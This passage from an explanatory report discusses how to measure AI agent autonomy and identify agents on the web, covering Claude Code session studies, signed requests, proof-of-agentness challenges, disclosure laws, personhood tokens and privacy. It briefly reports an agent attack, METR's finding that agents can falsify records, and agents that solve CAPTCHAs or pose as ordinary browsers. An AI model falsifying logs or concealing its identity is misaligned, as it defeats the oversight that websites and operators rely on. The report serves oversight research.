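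The model's speed also affects the result. Anthropic offers a mode that writes 2.5 times as fast, so a turn that consisted of 45 minutes of writing would take 18 minutes. The agent would seem less autonomous by this measure even though it did the same work.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) counts actions instead, across about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A user message led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes to more than 100.

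The researchers also had a language model identify the important decisions in each session and judge who made them. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Claude took about 16 actions per message when it made most of the decisions about what to do, and about eight when the user made most of the decisions about how to do the work.

These measures are much more direct than inference from public timestamps. Ten code changes on GitHub look the same whether they followed one instruction or ten, but a provider's log contains the instructions. Such a log might have shown whether MJ Rathbun's operator sent a message just before the attack on Shambaugh, which the 59-hour activity record couldn't show.

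But the turn times and action counts come only from interactive sessions, in which a person exchanges messages with Claude. The June study left out all other Claude Code use, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. Agents that a scheduler starts while their owners are asleep would probably be in the part left out.

The February study did cover agents that customers had built themselves. It used a sample of 998,481 tool calls, each a single use of a tool, such as running a command or sending an e-mail. Claude judged that a person was involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Manual checks showed that it sometimes saw human involvement where there was none but rarely missed it where it existed, so the true share of calls without a person is probably higher than 27%.

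Anthropic could not reliably tell which calls from these customer-built agents belonged to the same session. It could estimate whether a person was involved in a given call, but not how long the agent had been running. It also couldn't see whether a person reviewed the result later.

A provider may also need to read a message to know whether a person sent it, because a heartbeat sends the model text just as a person does. Unprompted activity is often routine maintenance. For example, Anthropic's sample included a group of calls in which agents checked on computer systems "during heartbeat checks", which Claude rated 8.0 out of 10 for autonomy but only 1.1 for risk.

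Another option is to inspect the agent's software. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, a separate paper despite its similar title, proposes scoring the code that runs an agent without running the agent. Inspecting the code could reveal a scheduler or a step that requires human approval, but not who prompted a particular post.

### Signed requests

A website can avoid guessing about an agent's identity if the agent identifies itself in a way that others can't forge. Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard for doing this. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe the current draft, which works roughly as follows:

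1. The agent's provider creates a secret key and a matching public key, and publishes the public key at a web address.
2. The agent uses the secret key to sign each request it sends to a website. The request includes the address of the public key, and the signature has an expiry time.
3. The website fetches the public key and checks the signature.
4. The website decides whether to allow, limit or block the request.

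A valid signature proves that someone with the secret key signed the request. Meunier and Major stress that it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorised the request. It also doesn't prove that a language model is involved, since an ordinary script can use the same key.

Large network companies already support the system. Akamai checks signatures for its customers and lets them allow, challenge, delay or block the signed traffic. Cloudflare uses signatures to recognise bots and agents. But few of the agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* identified themselves clearly:

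| Practice | Agents (out of 30) |
|---|---|
| Signs its requests | 1 |
| Publishes a stable name and internet addresses that websites can check | 7 |
| Presents itself as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection | 6 |

OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was the only one that signed its traffic. The survey describes agents in 2025, so more may sign now. Figures for the share of all agent traffic that is signed are hard to find.

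The security company HUMAN estimates that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew by 7,851% in a year, or roughly 80-fold (Fortune, 2026). Some of the growth could reflect better detection, and the percentage doesn't show how large the traffic was at the start.

Any operator can opt out by not signing, or abandon one web address and start again with another. Meunier and Major designed the system for honest operators who want websites to recognise them. They warn that a missing signature is not evidence of anything, because most requests don't have one.

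Websites therefore need other ways to find agents that don't identify themselves. Cloudflare's bot detection caught only one of the seven browsing agents in Wang and colleagues' study, while their own classifier recognised all seven.

Timing can help a website decide when to ask for identification. IETF's *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), another draft standard, describes sites that look for bot-like behaviour, such as many requests in quick succession, and restrict visitors who show it unless they authenticate. This is a sensible use of an unreliable test, because a person flagged by mistake might only have to log in. But the draft warns that identifying every bot could harm the open web.

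Signatures may not make an individual agent's timing easier to study. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* describes "signed agents" as acting for individual users rather than for one company. If thousands of people's agents sign with one provider's key, the signed traffic combines all their schedules and, like Wikipedia's editing totals, may hide when each person sleeps.

### Identifiers for individual agents

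A website that wants to follow one agent needs an identifier for that agent, not just for the company that provides it. Anthropic's February study cites Chan and colleagues (2024) on how agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs could make agents more visible.

An identifier would be most useful for judging autonomy if it came with a log of what triggered each action. For example, the log might show that a heartbeat started one post and a message from the owner started the next. But the operator might control the log, and agents can also falsify records, as METR found in its investigation of the attack on Hugging Face.

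*Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) proposes a way to check whether a language model is taking part at all. A website generates a long story containing random facts, then asks a question that requires understanding it. The website can calculate the answer from the facts it chose, but a simple script would struggle to work it out from the text. In a test with 100 challenges, eight language models answered 96.5% of the questions correctly. Each challenge used an average of 1,647 tokens, which adds to the cost of every check.

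They also tried to recognise agents from their behaviour on a website and the technical details of their requests. They recorded 720 visits by 12 people, six versions of ordinary bots and three versions of AI agents. Four classifiers had an average accuracy of 95.8% on shopping tasks not used in training. The study included few people and AI agents, so it is unclear how well this would work on the wider web.

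A correct answer to one of the challenges doesn't show that a language model controls the account. A person could answer it, or a script could send only the challenge to a model and do everything else itself. Even if a model does control the account, the answer doesn't show whether anyone told it to act.

### Disclosure rules

A law can require operators to reveal that an AI system is involved. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers from 2 August 2026 to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A California law in force since 2019 bans using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote.

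These rules could help establish whether an account is automated or run by an AI system, but they don't require anyone to say whether a person prompted a particular post. An account could truthfully carry the label "AI agent" even if its owner dictates every post.

Disclosing AI involvement was far from standard practice in 2025. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found no documented policy of doing so by default for 21 of the 30 agents it covered. Companies that sell tools for building agents generally left disclosure to their customers.

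Websites and agent developers also disagree about what agents should reveal. According to the same survey, Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's browsing agent, Comet, did not identify itself. Perplexity argues that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant" when they fetch something for a user.

### Proof of personhood

A website could ask visitors to prove they are people instead of trying to identify agents. A proof of personhood is a credential that shows its holder is a real person, ideally without revealing who. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles many websites use to keep bots out, have a similar purpose but don't provide a lasting credential. Wang and colleagues note that browsing agents can use their language models to solve CAPTCHAs.

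Private Access Control Tokens (PACT) take a related approach. Galilee, Papper and Galloni explain in *Building an open Agentic Internet* that many website operators already know from a customer's logins, behaviour or purchases that the customer is a person. The site can issue a token that confirms this without identifying the customer, whose agent can then present it to other sites. Cloudflare announced the system with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify.

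A PACT token is evidence that there is a person behind an agent. If sites limit how many tokens each person gets, this could make it harder for one operator to run thousands of accounts. But PACT deliberately lets agents use the tokens, so a token can't show that a person took or requested a particular action.

Nobody has to use such a token, but refusing could become inconvenient if many websites start to expect one. People who rarely log in or buy anything online might find it hard to get a site to vouch for them.

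### What monitoring reveals about people

Timing analysis can intrude on people's privacy even though it doesn't require reading their messages. A record of when someone is active can reveal when they sleep, whether they work nights and roughly which time zone they are in. A sudden change in the pattern might coincide with a new baby, an illness or the loss of a job.

The longer a platform keeps these records, the more they reveal about people. To compare accounts with their own past, as described in the previous section, the platform has to store everyone's usual hours. If 1% of accounts are agents, that means storing the hours of 99 people for every agent it might find. It could reduce the privacy risk by storing only hourly totals and deleting them after a few weeks, but it would then have less evidence of slow changes.

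Outside researchers can build similar profiles from public posts without the account holders' knowledge. Aledavood and colleagues measured daily habits in phone records that were stable enough to tell people apart roughly, so a profile might also help link someone's anonymous account to one under their own name.

A model provider's records are much more sensitive because they include what people wrote. For its February study, Anthropic had Claude classify the data through a privacy-preserving tool, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading it themselves. This protected customers but limited how thoroughly the researchers could check Claude's judgements.

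Signed requests can expose people too. Meunier and Major advise against linking a key to a particular person, because websites could use the key to track that person. If someone prompts a personal agent by hand and the agent has its own key, the times of its signed requests show each site it visits some of the times its owner was awake.
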